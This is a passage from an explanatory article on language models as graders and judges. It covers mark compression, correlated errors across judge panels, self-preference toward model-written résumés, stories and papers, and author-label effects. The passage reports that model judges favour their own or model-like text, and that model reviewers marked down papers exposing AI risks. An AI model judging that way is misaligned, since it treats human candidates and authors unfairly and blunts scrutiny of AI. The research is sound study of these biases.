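n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. The reference answers could contain mistakes too, but when the researchers deliberately flipped up to a tenth of them, the error correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed.

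A larger panel may not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five weaker models to six leading ones, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of the three leading models alone.

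If the models share an error, correcting all their marks might remove it. Corsi and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, adding a constant, worked fairly well for a model that was consistently harsh. Adding 3.9 marks to every assignment raised Claude's kappa from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71. The second multiplied each mark's distance from the average by between 1.4 and 2.1, to make the marks as spread out as the human ones. Claude's kappa rose again, to 0.491, but its mean absolute error rose to 7.58, worse than before any correction.

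Stretching the machine's marks to restore their spread fails because it magnifies mistakes along with real differences. Suppose two essays both deserve 61, and the machine gives them 58 and 64. Doubling each mark's distance from 61 turns them into 55 and 67, which widens the gap from 6 marks to 12. Stretching adds no information about which essays deserve the highest and lowest marks.

Changing the prompt worked no better. Warning the models about bunched marks improved none of them and made Claude's marks slightly less accurate. Giving them the full rubric also helped none of them, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks compared with no rubric. Gemini's accuracy varied most with the prompt, with a root mean squared error between 8.6 and 11.9, compared with 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT-5.4.

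### What the machine marks followed

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as word count, sentence length, range of vocabulary and spelling errors, to see which were related to the marks. The human marks correlated reliably with five of the features, and the models' combined marks with 20. The researchers then condensed the features into six broader dimensions, which, together with the student's university, accounted for 11.1% of the variation in human marks, 38.5% in the models' combined marks and between 32% and 37% for each model separately.

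Some of that gap is expected, because nothing about an essay can predict the random part of a human mark. Longer and more informative assignments got higher marks from both kinds of marker, and this effect was about 86% as large in the combined machine marks as in the human marks. But the machine marks reproduced only 27% of the overall difference between assignments. Compression therefore left the reward for length and information largely intact while removing much of the other difference between assignments, including whatever the human markers saw in the argument.

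The models also gave higher marks for sentence complexity and readability, a dimension that had no detectable effect on the human marks. The estimate for human markers is uncertain enough that they may have slightly preferred it too. The reliance on surface features also varied between universities. At Manchester Metropolitan, 29 of the 33 features were more strongly linked to the machine marks than to the human marks, compared with 14 at Nottingham.

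### Overmarking at Cardiff

A smaller study found the same compression but an average error in the other direction. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, chose 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words to cover a wide range of marks. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked each essay on seven criteria under four conditions, and the researchers combined the seven marks using the course's weights.

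The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations of model and condition averaged higher, by up to 7.3 marks, though one of the seven was too close to the human average to distinguish from it. The eighth averaged 3.6 marks lower. The slope was 0.038, even flatter than in the psychology study. An essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 marks more from the models, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 13 fewer.

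The two studies conflict less than their averages suggest. A judge that pulls marks towards a centre will overmark a group on average if its centre is above the group's average and undermark it if the centre is below. The models' marks for the psychology assignments centred on about 61, below the human averages at all three universities. In the bioscience study the centre changed with the procedure, so whether a judge is generous or harsh on average can depend on how the chat is set up. When the models had the rubric and marked all the essays one after another in the same chat, their average marks were about 73. When they had only the rubric and the essay, the averages were 67 for ChatGPT-4o and 62 for GPT-5.1. Adding human marks for other essays, with or without the feedback, brought only modest and inconsistent improvements.

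Combining the criteria also hid large errors. In one condition, ChatGPT-4o's average mark for essay content was 16.1 above the human average. Cardiff University's press statement *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) mentions a 40-mark gap "at the individual essay level", but in the paper that gap is for one criterion, essay organisation. The models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human marker's to 21 above, which is still enough to move a student by two degree classes.

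### Where models matched the examiners

Other studies have found that models agree with examiners as closely as another examiner would. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) collected 32,534 answers, some handwritten, to mock GCSE questions in English language, maths, biology, chemistry and physics. GCSEs are the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, with a one-line instruction to mark it.

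In each subject, the best model agreed with the two examiners more closely, on average, than the examiners agreed with each other. In English, the model's average kappa with the examiners was 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners. The corresponding figures were 0.86 and 0.84 in maths, and 0.74 and 0.69 in the sciences. Smaller, cheaper models did nearly as well as the best ones.

The three authors work for Medly AI, which supplied the questions from its mock exams and has an obvious interest in showing that machine marking works. The company has released part of the data, so others can check some of the results. The authors chose the best model for each subject after seeing the scores, which inflates the figures a little, and the English result is based on only eight questions.

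A machine can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other, because each examiner's marks contain errors. Suppose each mark is the true quality plus the examiner's own random error, and the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance in quality. The two examiners' marks will then correlate at 0.80, while a machine that measured quality perfectly would correlate with each of them at 0.89. A machine with some error of its own would still correlate with each examiner at more than 0.80, as long as its error is smaller than an examiner's.

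Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used this idea to build a fairer test. They had two sets of university exam scripts in computer science, from 570 and 1,038 students, each with marks from two human graders. On the first exam, out of 35, the graders differed by 2.61 marks on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models, differed from the average of the two graders by only 1.64. That comparison favours the machine, because averaging two graders cancels some of their errors. So for each student the researchers calculated

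d = ½(|AI − G₁| + |AI − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

where AI is the model's mark and G₁ and G₂ are the graders' marks. If the graders gave 24 and 30 and the model gave 28, the model is 3 marks from a grader on average, the graders are 6 apart, and d is −3. A negative average means that the model disagrees with the graders less than they disagree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54, so it passed the harder test too. GPT-5.5 was about level with a human grader, and Claude Opus 5 was significantly worse, at +1.13.

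### What differs between the studies

| Study | Work | What the model received besides the work | Human marks per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | University psychology essays and reports, out of 100 | Typical share of marks in each class; grade boundaries for GPT-5.4 only | 1 |
| Kay and colleagues | First-year bioscience essays, out of 100 | Rubric with seven criteria; in some conditions, human marks and feedback | 1 |
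| Fox and colleagues | GCSE answers, from short sums to 40-mark English essays | Question and mark scheme | 2 |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Computer code, out of 35 and about 65 | Question, rubric, worked solution and marking guidelines | 2 |

The type of task can be at most part of the explanation. A mark scheme for finding a highest common factor lists the steps that earn marks, whereas a psychology lecturer has to weigh up an argument. But the models also did well on GCSE creative writing, which examiners mark by choosing the description that fits best.

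More detailed guidance seems to help when it gives the model something to check the work against. In the first computer-science exam, removing the worked solution changed a cheaper Gemini model's marking from slightly harsh to clearly generous. Kay and colleagues suspect that rubrics which separate grades by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" give a model little guidance. That would fit the finding that the universities' full rubrics didn't improve the psychology marks, although neither study tested the idea directly.

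Different models can also give different marks to the same scripts. On the first computer-science exam, GPT-5.4, one of the models in the psychology study, had an error of 4.69 marks, while the newer GPT-5.5 had an error of 2.43. Some of the gap between the psychology and GCSE results may therefore come from improvements in the models. But newer models are not reliably closer to human marks. GPT-6 Sol, for example, marked student data projects very harshly.

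The prompt can matter more than any of this. Habibullah and colleagues added a short introduction, of a kind an instructor might well write, telling the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to give the minimum defensible score, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". On the first exam, it ruined the marks given by 14 of the 17 models with publicly available weights, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became harsher but kept working. On the second exam, it improved the marks from seven of those 17 models, because they had been too generous and the added harshness cancelled part of the error. A school would need to test more than one prompt to find these effects.

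Kappa is especially sensitive to the spread of marks. Fox and colleagues chose answers from the full range of attainment, while university students have already been selected and most of their marks fall within 20 points of each other. This should make kappas from universities lower even if the marking is equally good. However, Corsi and colleagues calculated that the different mix of grades accounted for only 12% of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the error was 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The assignments may have been harder for a model to judge, or the human marks may have been less consistent, and one mark per assignment isn't enough to tell which. The researchers conclude that a university needs evidence from its own assignments.

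Training can reduce the compression of models' marks. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams and tested them on students whose work they had not seen. Before training, Llama 3.1's marks had a standard deviation of 2.1 on the first exam, against 8.0 for the graders' average. After training, the five models' standard deviations were between 7.3 and 7.5, and nearly all of the models agreed with the graders better than the graders agreed with each other. The harsh introduction also hardly affected the trained models. This approach needs thousands of marked answers, which a university department with a few dozen essays per assignment doesn't have.

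### Inconsistent human marks as a benchmark

All these results use human marks as the benchmark. A correlation with human marks supports convergent validity, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the support is weak if the human marks are not valid themselves. The people who rate machine-written text often work from vague instructions, and when they are very uncertain, the correlation can look higher than it should. The criticism also applies to examiners, though less strongly because they have training and published mark schemes. On the first computer-science exam, the average gap between two graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks depending on the pair.

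A school choosing between examiners and a model also has reason to judge the model less strictly if the examiners are inconsistent. If the model agrees with examiners better than they agree with each other, a pupil whose English essay would otherwise go to one examiner loses nothing in consistency. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalises this comparison by leaving out each human annotator in turn and checking whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. Someone could abuse the test by picking weak annotators for the model to beat, so the paper recommends that researchers always report how well the humans agree with each other.

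Consistent marking can also hide a question that the marking rules leave open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models marked the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Average kappa was 0.71 among the models and 0.47 among the examiners. Most of the difference came from three answers on a point that the exam regulations did not cover. Without those three, the models and the examiners were about equally consistent. The examiners' disagreement was useful because it exposed this gap in the rules. Habibullah and colleagues similarly say that "better" in their own results means "more reliable, not more correct".

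The argument for a lower bar is strongest for random error. Suppose a student's degree depends on ten essays, and each human mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If a different person marks each essay, the error in the student's average has a standard deviation of about 1.6, because generous and harsh marks partly cancel. If one model marks all ten and takes about 12 marks off first-class work, as in the psychology study, a student who deserves a First every time ends up about 12 marks short. Even if the model's typical error on a single essay were no larger than a person's, the student would be much worse off, because the model's errors would all go the same way.

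## Why model judges can favour text that reads like a model's

Some errors that models share depend on how a text is written. In the illustrative equation for a machine mark, the coefficient *c* is the number of points a judge adds for a full style match. Machine marks of university work follow surface features far more closely than human marks do. This suggests that *c* is above 0, but it can't show that judges reward a model-like style in particular.

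Research on self-preference provides more direct evidence. If model judges favour only text they wrote themselves, people who used the same model as the judge gain an advantage. If judges favour any similar text, the advantage extends to people who used other chatbots and to some who used none.

### Recognition or predictability

One proposed mechanism is that the judge recognises its own text. Models can pick out their own writing better than chance, even when they aren't told who wrote it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, cite earlier work in which the models that did this best also favoured their own text most. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a similar link. They also found much stronger self-preference when a judge compared two texts side by side than when it marked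 each one alone, perhaps because comparison makes the familiar text easier to spot.

The other mechanism needs no recognition. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity uses those probabilities to measure how unpredictable a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the text was as hard to predict as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists mostly of tokens the model gave a high probability.

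A judge that simply scores low-perplexity text higher will therefore appear to favour itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Of the six judges for which they could calculate perplexity, five tended to prefer the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. These six were small, early models, and the researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference. Later Llama models also followed perplexity more than people did.

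If a judge favours text because it recognises it as its own, an employer can solve the problem by choosing a judge that few applicants use. But if a judge favours predictable text, switching may achieve little, because companies train their models on much of the same material, and sometimes on one another's output. A paragraph that is easy for ChatGPT to predict is probably easy for Claude or Gemini too, so an applicant with unusual phrasing would lose marks with all of them.

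Perplexity explains only part of the preference. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) had judges choose between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

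In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints instead of prose. Models had picked the constraints from a shared list, so there was no writing style to like or dislike, but each model's picks still had a detectable pattern. When the judges didn't know who had made the picks, self-preference disappeared. The judges scored their own picks slightly lower than other models' picks, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and the severity of the judge. This suggests that the bias comes from wording, though the patterns in the picks may also have been too faint for the judges to recognise.

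### The résumé experiment

Applicants now use chatbots to write résumés, and employers use models to screen them. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short summary of the candidate from each résumé and had a language model write a new one from the rest. The two summaries described the same person with the same record. The same model then saw only the two summaries, in random order, and chose the stronger one. The researchers repeated this with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3. These models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

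The researchers measured the bias in two ways. The simpler measure, statistical parity, compares how often each kind of summary wins:

bias = P(chosen | judge's own summary) − P(chosen | human summary)

Every pair has one winner, so if the judge's own summary wins with probability p, the human one wins with probability 1 − p and the bias is 2p − 1. A bias of 0.60 therefore means that the judge picks its own summary 80% of the time, four times as often as the human one. The figure is easy to misread as "60% of the time" or "60% more often".

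On this measure, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with biases from 0.26 to 0.98. But a model may simply write better summaries, so the other measure, equal opportunity, takes quality into account:

bias = P(own chosen | own is better) − P(human chosen | human is better)

If a judge picks its own summary 95% of the time when that summary is better, but picks the human summary only 35% of the time when the human one is better, its bias is the difference, 0.60. Wataoka and colleagues used the same measure for GPT-4, which agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, a bias of 0.52.

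To use this measure, somebody has to decide which summary is better. Xu and colleagues mainly relied on a regression that adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and how well the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The regression produces a coefficient β, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks its own summary when those features are equal. The bias is then

e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

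When the odds are 4 to 1, the bias is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60, so it means the same as in the simpler measure. The five larger models had biases of 67% to 82%, so they picked their own summary about 84% to 91% of the time. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, had biases of 28% and 11.6%, and the smallest, LLaMA 3.2 1B, did not favour its own text.

Length and tone are rough measures of quality. They don't show whether a summary mentions the candidate's best achievement, which a model that has read the whole résumé may be good at finding. The human summaries also ran from 3 to 1,216 words, while the researchers asked the models for 32 to 84. The regression adjusts for word count, but a three-word summary is unlikely to be good. Part of the 67% to 82% therefore probably reflects quality.

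Differences in quality are unlikely to explain all of the preference. The researchers had online participants compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 each kept choosing their own summary even where the participants thought the human one was better. This is the study's best evidence of bias, but it is thin, with three participants for each comparison and 30 pairs for each participant. The bias was smaller, but still present, when the models only polished a person's summary, which is probably closer to how many applicants use a chatbot.

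Comparisons between two models' summaries gave much less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of both rivals, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summary over its own about 70% of the time. When the researchers used the participants' judgements of quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge mainly favours its own work. A judge that prefers its own summary to a person's, and DeepSeek's to its own, would probably prefer DeepSeek's to the person's, but the experiment didn't include that pairing.

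Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting to see how the bias could affect applicants. Each run entered five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the judge's own, and the judge chose four of the ten résumés. Without bias, it would choose two of each version on average. Across 24 occupations, with 30 runs each, the versions with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. A 60% advantage, taken as a ratio, gives them about 2.5 of the 4 places. The gap was widest in sales and accounting and narrowest in agriculture and car-related jobs. Exactly half the résumés in the simulation had summaries from the judge's model. If nearly all applicants used that model, the bias would hurt the few who didn't more and help the rest little.

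The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to look only at the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small LLaMA models that had little or no self-preference.

| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
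| LLaMA 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction cut the bias by 17% to 62%, depending on the model, but GPT-4o still picked its own summary about four times in five. The vote cut the bias by 60% to 71%. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also halve it, because both tosses would sometimes go against the judge, whichever way it voted. So a lower bias doesn't mean that the panel chose better résumés. An employer would need to check the panel's choices against those of good recruiters.

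### Better text, a preferred style or a generous rubric

Model-written text can outscore human text because it is better, because the judge scores its style higher even when the quality is equal, or because the rubric gives marks for things that models do reliably, such as spelling. Only the second is a fault in the judge. If the rubric is the cause, human markers who follow it will produce the same gap in scores.

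Model text is often better by human standards. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared written feedback from nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model on 90 students' answers in a programming course. Three of the researchers scored all the feedback out of 10 without knowing its source. The assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and o1's average of 8.5 was higher than seven of the nine. When o1 did the scoring, it marked its own feedback higher than the researchers had and the assistants' feedback lower. The gap in o1's scores was therefore only partly deserved, but a study that used only those scores would have reported all of it as a difference in quality.

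One way to remove the deserved part is to compare the judge's score for its own text with a trusted score for the same text, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes. Pombal and colleagues used tasks in which a computer could supply the trusted answer, such as whether a program passes a test. They looked only at requirements that a text had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. Their measure is

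ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own text ÷ rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' text

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failed answers and 4% of other models' failed answers has a ratio of 1.5. On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two small error rates. On simple writing instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above it.

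When a model judge passes a broken program that it wrote, it seems more likely that the model misread the problem both while writing the code and while checking it than that it preferred its own style. Similarly, a pupil who learned a wrong explanation from a chatbot may get credit for it in an exam if the same chatbot does the marking.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each write 30 short texts and then mark all 90 out of 10. Some judges are harsher than others and some writers are better, so Popov estimated both effects from the cases where a judge marked another company's text, then used them to predict the mark each judge would give its own text if it had no self-preference. GPT-6.1 Sol's marks for its own texts were 0.34 above the prediction and Gemini's were 0.55 above, while Claude's were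 0.28 below. Models of the same generation can therefore differ in whether they favour their own text or mark it down. However, these figures only compare one model's text with another's, and a candidate who writes without help needs to know how a judge treats human text compared with model text.

### Stories and research papers

Two studies make that comparison with judges that had not written the text. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people from an online writing forum and 100 by five models from five companies. In all, 115 people and Llama 3.3 rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them.

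| Quality | People: human stories | People: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People found little difference, clearly preferring the model stories on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge scored the model stories higher on all 11 and gave every model story full marks on six. On fluency, novelty and authenticity, the judge's gap was two to five times as large as people's. On overall creativity the gaps were almost the same, about 0.1, but the judge had given nearly everything a 5, which left no room for a larger gap.

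The more predictable a story was to a Llama model, the higher the model judge tended to score it on every quality, including novelty and originality. People also slightly favoured predictable stories, rating them as more effective and more detailed.

The human ratings in this study are weaker evidence than its size suggests. Each story had only about two ratings. Nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read in Italian, and Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian. Some raters may therefore have compared model stories with human stories in a model's wording, which would hide differences in style.

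Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested much longer texts in *LLM-REVal*, a study of peer review. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same topic as each one. The DeepSeek system predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped the claimed improvements at the level in the matching human paper. In a revised version of the study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed all the papers on a 10-point scale.

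All three model reviewers gave the model-written papers higher average scores than the human-written ones, by 0.33 points for GPT-5.5, 0.17 for DeepSeek and 0.14 for Gemini. These differences are small, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold of 6, and Gemini would have accepted 71% of the model-written papers and 47% of the human-written ones. The DeepSeek reviewer is a newer relative of the models that wrote the papers, but it did not have the largest gap. This fits a preference for model-like text better than it fits recognition of text from related models.

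The researchers then checked the scores against human opinion. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared pairs of papers without knowing who or what had written them, with two people judging each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model-written paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. But the check covered only 15 of the 100 pairs, the ones in which the reviewing model had favoured the model-written paper most.

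That selection limits what the result can show. Suppose a judge has no bias but makes random errors. In some pairs, those errors will raise the model paper's score or lower the human paper's, and the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model paper will include many of these cases. People who reread those pairs will often disagree with the judge, even though it is unbiased over all 100. The check does show that the largest gaps in favour of model papers were often unjustified, but estimating how often people would prefer the human paper across all the pairs would need a random sample. Two opinions on each of 15 pairs also give only 30 judgements, of which 17 favoured the human papers and 10 the model ones. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

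Li and colleagues avoided the selection problem by having a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, including the results. When the model had rewritten 40% of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The increase is close to a direct estimate of *c*, because the research stayed the same. Some of it could still be deserved, since rewriting can make a paper clearer.

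Besides favouring polish, the model reviewers scored papers that expose the failures or risks of AI systems 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even when human reviewers had scored them equally. A match with a model's style can therefore include an upbeat tone as well as vocabulary and sentence structure.

### A rubric that pays for polish

In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, human markers also scored model essays well above those by school pupils. Three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by pupils and 24 by four models, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The model essays averaged 71.8 points and the pupils' essays 53.4.

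Two criteria, spelling and a suitably formal register, accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7% of the gap. Every reader gave full marks for spelling to every model essay and for register to nearly every one. The pupils had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on all three. The rubric gave half its points to expression, whereas the official Korean framework it drew on gives expression 10 points out of 45. Different weights would have changed the gap.

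A teacher may well want to reward spelling, so this does not make the rubric wrong. But once a model can supply perfect spelling on request, those points depend on the tools pupils used as well as on what they can do. Having people mark instead of models wouldn't help, because people gave these marks.

The study is small, and its readers were not fully blind. They had learned in an earlier phase which essays came from models, then helped write the rubric, and they guessed the source of each essay as they scored it. The gap also shrank from about 25 points for primary-school essays to about 9 for high-school ones. The models may not have written much like young children even when the prompt asked them to, but two pupils at each level are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

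### Where the preference did not appear

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), a study of search engines, found no general bias towards model-written text. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 pairs of a search query and a passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged how relevant each version was to the query. The rewritten passages did not score higher than the originals, and slightly more of them landed in the lower relevance categories, even though both models were from the Gemini family.

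The difference may come from the task. Whether a passage answers a question depends mostly on its content rather than its style, while the quality of a résumé summary or a story depends far more on taste. If so, *c* should be smaller for a physics answer with a detailed mark scheme than for a personal statement, but none of these studies tested both kinds of work with the same judge.

Balog and colleagues found another kind of bias. They compared an ideal ranking of passages, based on human judgements of relevance, with rankings by search systems that use language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideal ranking scored 0.89 and one of the model-based systems 0.73 when people judged relevance. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and the model-based system 0.92. The passages were ordinary human text, so wording can't explain the reversal. The judge and the ranking systems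 seem to favour the same kinds of answer. In an exam, a judge with this fault would favour pupils who choose the points a model would choose, even if they write them in their own words.

### What happens when the judge sees an author's name

In all the results so far, the judges had no information about the author. Labelling a text as written by a person or a model changes the scores, often in favour of text labelled as human. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of these, then asked 556 people and 13 models which passage better fitted the intended style.

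| Labels on the two passages | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models were almost evenly split. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3 points, both towards the passage labelled as human. The effect was about as large when the researchers used the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. The even split without labels is also evidence against a general preference for model text, though the human writer here was a celebrated novelist, not a typical applicant.

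Chae and colleagues found a different pattern when labels attributed the choices to the judge itself or to another. The judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another's, whoever had actually produced it.

In his experiment with current models, Popov labelled each text only with a name in its file name, such as "from Claude" or "from Catherine". On model-written texts, all three judges scored files with a chatbot's name lower than files with a person's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10. In a second test, on four documents that Popov had written without AI help, the effect varied with the judge and the document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.77 points higher with a rival chatbot's name in the file name than with a neutral one, and scored a different document 0.11 points lower.

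A school or employer can avoid these effects by removing names and file labels before marking. This would not remove the self-preference in Popov's unlabelled texts, because that preference came from the writing itself.

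## What a model measures when it scores empathy and other traits

A model judge that ignored style and marked as consistently as the best examiners could still produce misleading scores if nobody had settled what the scores measure. This is rarely a problem for physics answers, but it is a serious one for empathy, because people use the word for several different things and a transcript is good evidence for only some of them.

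### Four meanings of an empathy score

When a caller tells a legal adviser that her husband has died, an empathy score for the call might measure any of four things. Expressed empathy is what the adviser's words convey, such as whether he acknowledged her loss. Perceived empathy is whether she felt understood. Empathic accuracy is how accurately he read her feelings, for example whether he noticed that she was more frightened about money than sad. Trait empathy is his tendency to care about other people's feelings in any setting.

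A person can be high in one kind of empathy and low in another. A con artist may read feelings well without caring about them, and a kind person may say something clumsy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, measured how closely trait and expressed empathy are related, as part of an experiment on coaching. They asked 968 people in the United States to comfort a chatbot playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Each person had three four-minute typed conversations, and a model judge scored their messages on six behaviours, such as validating emotions. Participants' answers to two questionnaires about how empathic they were explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the judge's scores, which is a correlation of about 0.06.

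Participants' views of their own conversations also differed from the judge's. Of the participants, 87% reported that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the judge put the figure at 9%. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since people often misjudge themselves, and comforting a chatbot may not bring out the empathy someone shows a friend. Still, these results don't support an employer treating a score for messages as a fact about someone's character.

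Empathic accuracy is hard to score from a transcript for a different reason. The scorer has to know what the caller felt and what the adviser thought the caller felt, and a call rarely records either. Models can read feelings from text. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Claude and Gemini judge the feelings of people who had told emotional stories from their own lives. Using only the words, the models matched or beat 127 students, some of whom had watched the videos. The emotional intelligence tests that ChatGPT wrote avoid the need for such records by using invented situations with a fixed answer, but this takes them further from what people do in a real conversation.

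### From one transcript to a claim about a person

The chain of inferences behind a score gets longer when the claim is about somebody's character.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The transcript contains what the adviser said | Spot checks against recordings, across different accents |
| The score reflects how empathic the words are | Agreement with trained raters who use the same definition |
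| The words made the caller feel understood | The caller's own report |
| The adviser's other calls would score similarly | Scores for many calls with comparable callers |
| The pattern reflects a lasting trait | Strong links to other measures of empathy, and weaker links to measures of different qualities, such as vocabulary |

The step from one call to many is the easiest to put in numbers. Let r be the correlation between the scores of two calls by the same adviser. The reliability of an average over n calls, by a standard formula named after Spearman and Brown, is

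nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, a single call has a reliability of 0.3, but an average over ten calls has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Scoring every call, as the Co-op does, therefore makes an adviser's average more reliable, but it doesn't correct for differences in caseload. An adviser who mostly speaks to the newly bereaved will have a different average from one who mostly drafts wills for healthy people, however many calls the software scores.

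Weak correlations also compound. Suppose a score correlates at 0.8 with how empathic an adviser's words are on one call, the empathy of those words correlates at 0.55 with how the adviser usually talks, and the adviser's usual way of talking correlates at 0.3 with trait empathy. If these measures are related only through the steps between them, the correlations multiply, and the score correlates with the trait at 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.3, or about 0.13. Even with unlimited calls and flawless scoring, that figure could not exceed 0.3, the correlation between the adviser's usual way of talking and the trait.

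### 200 conversations and four frameworks

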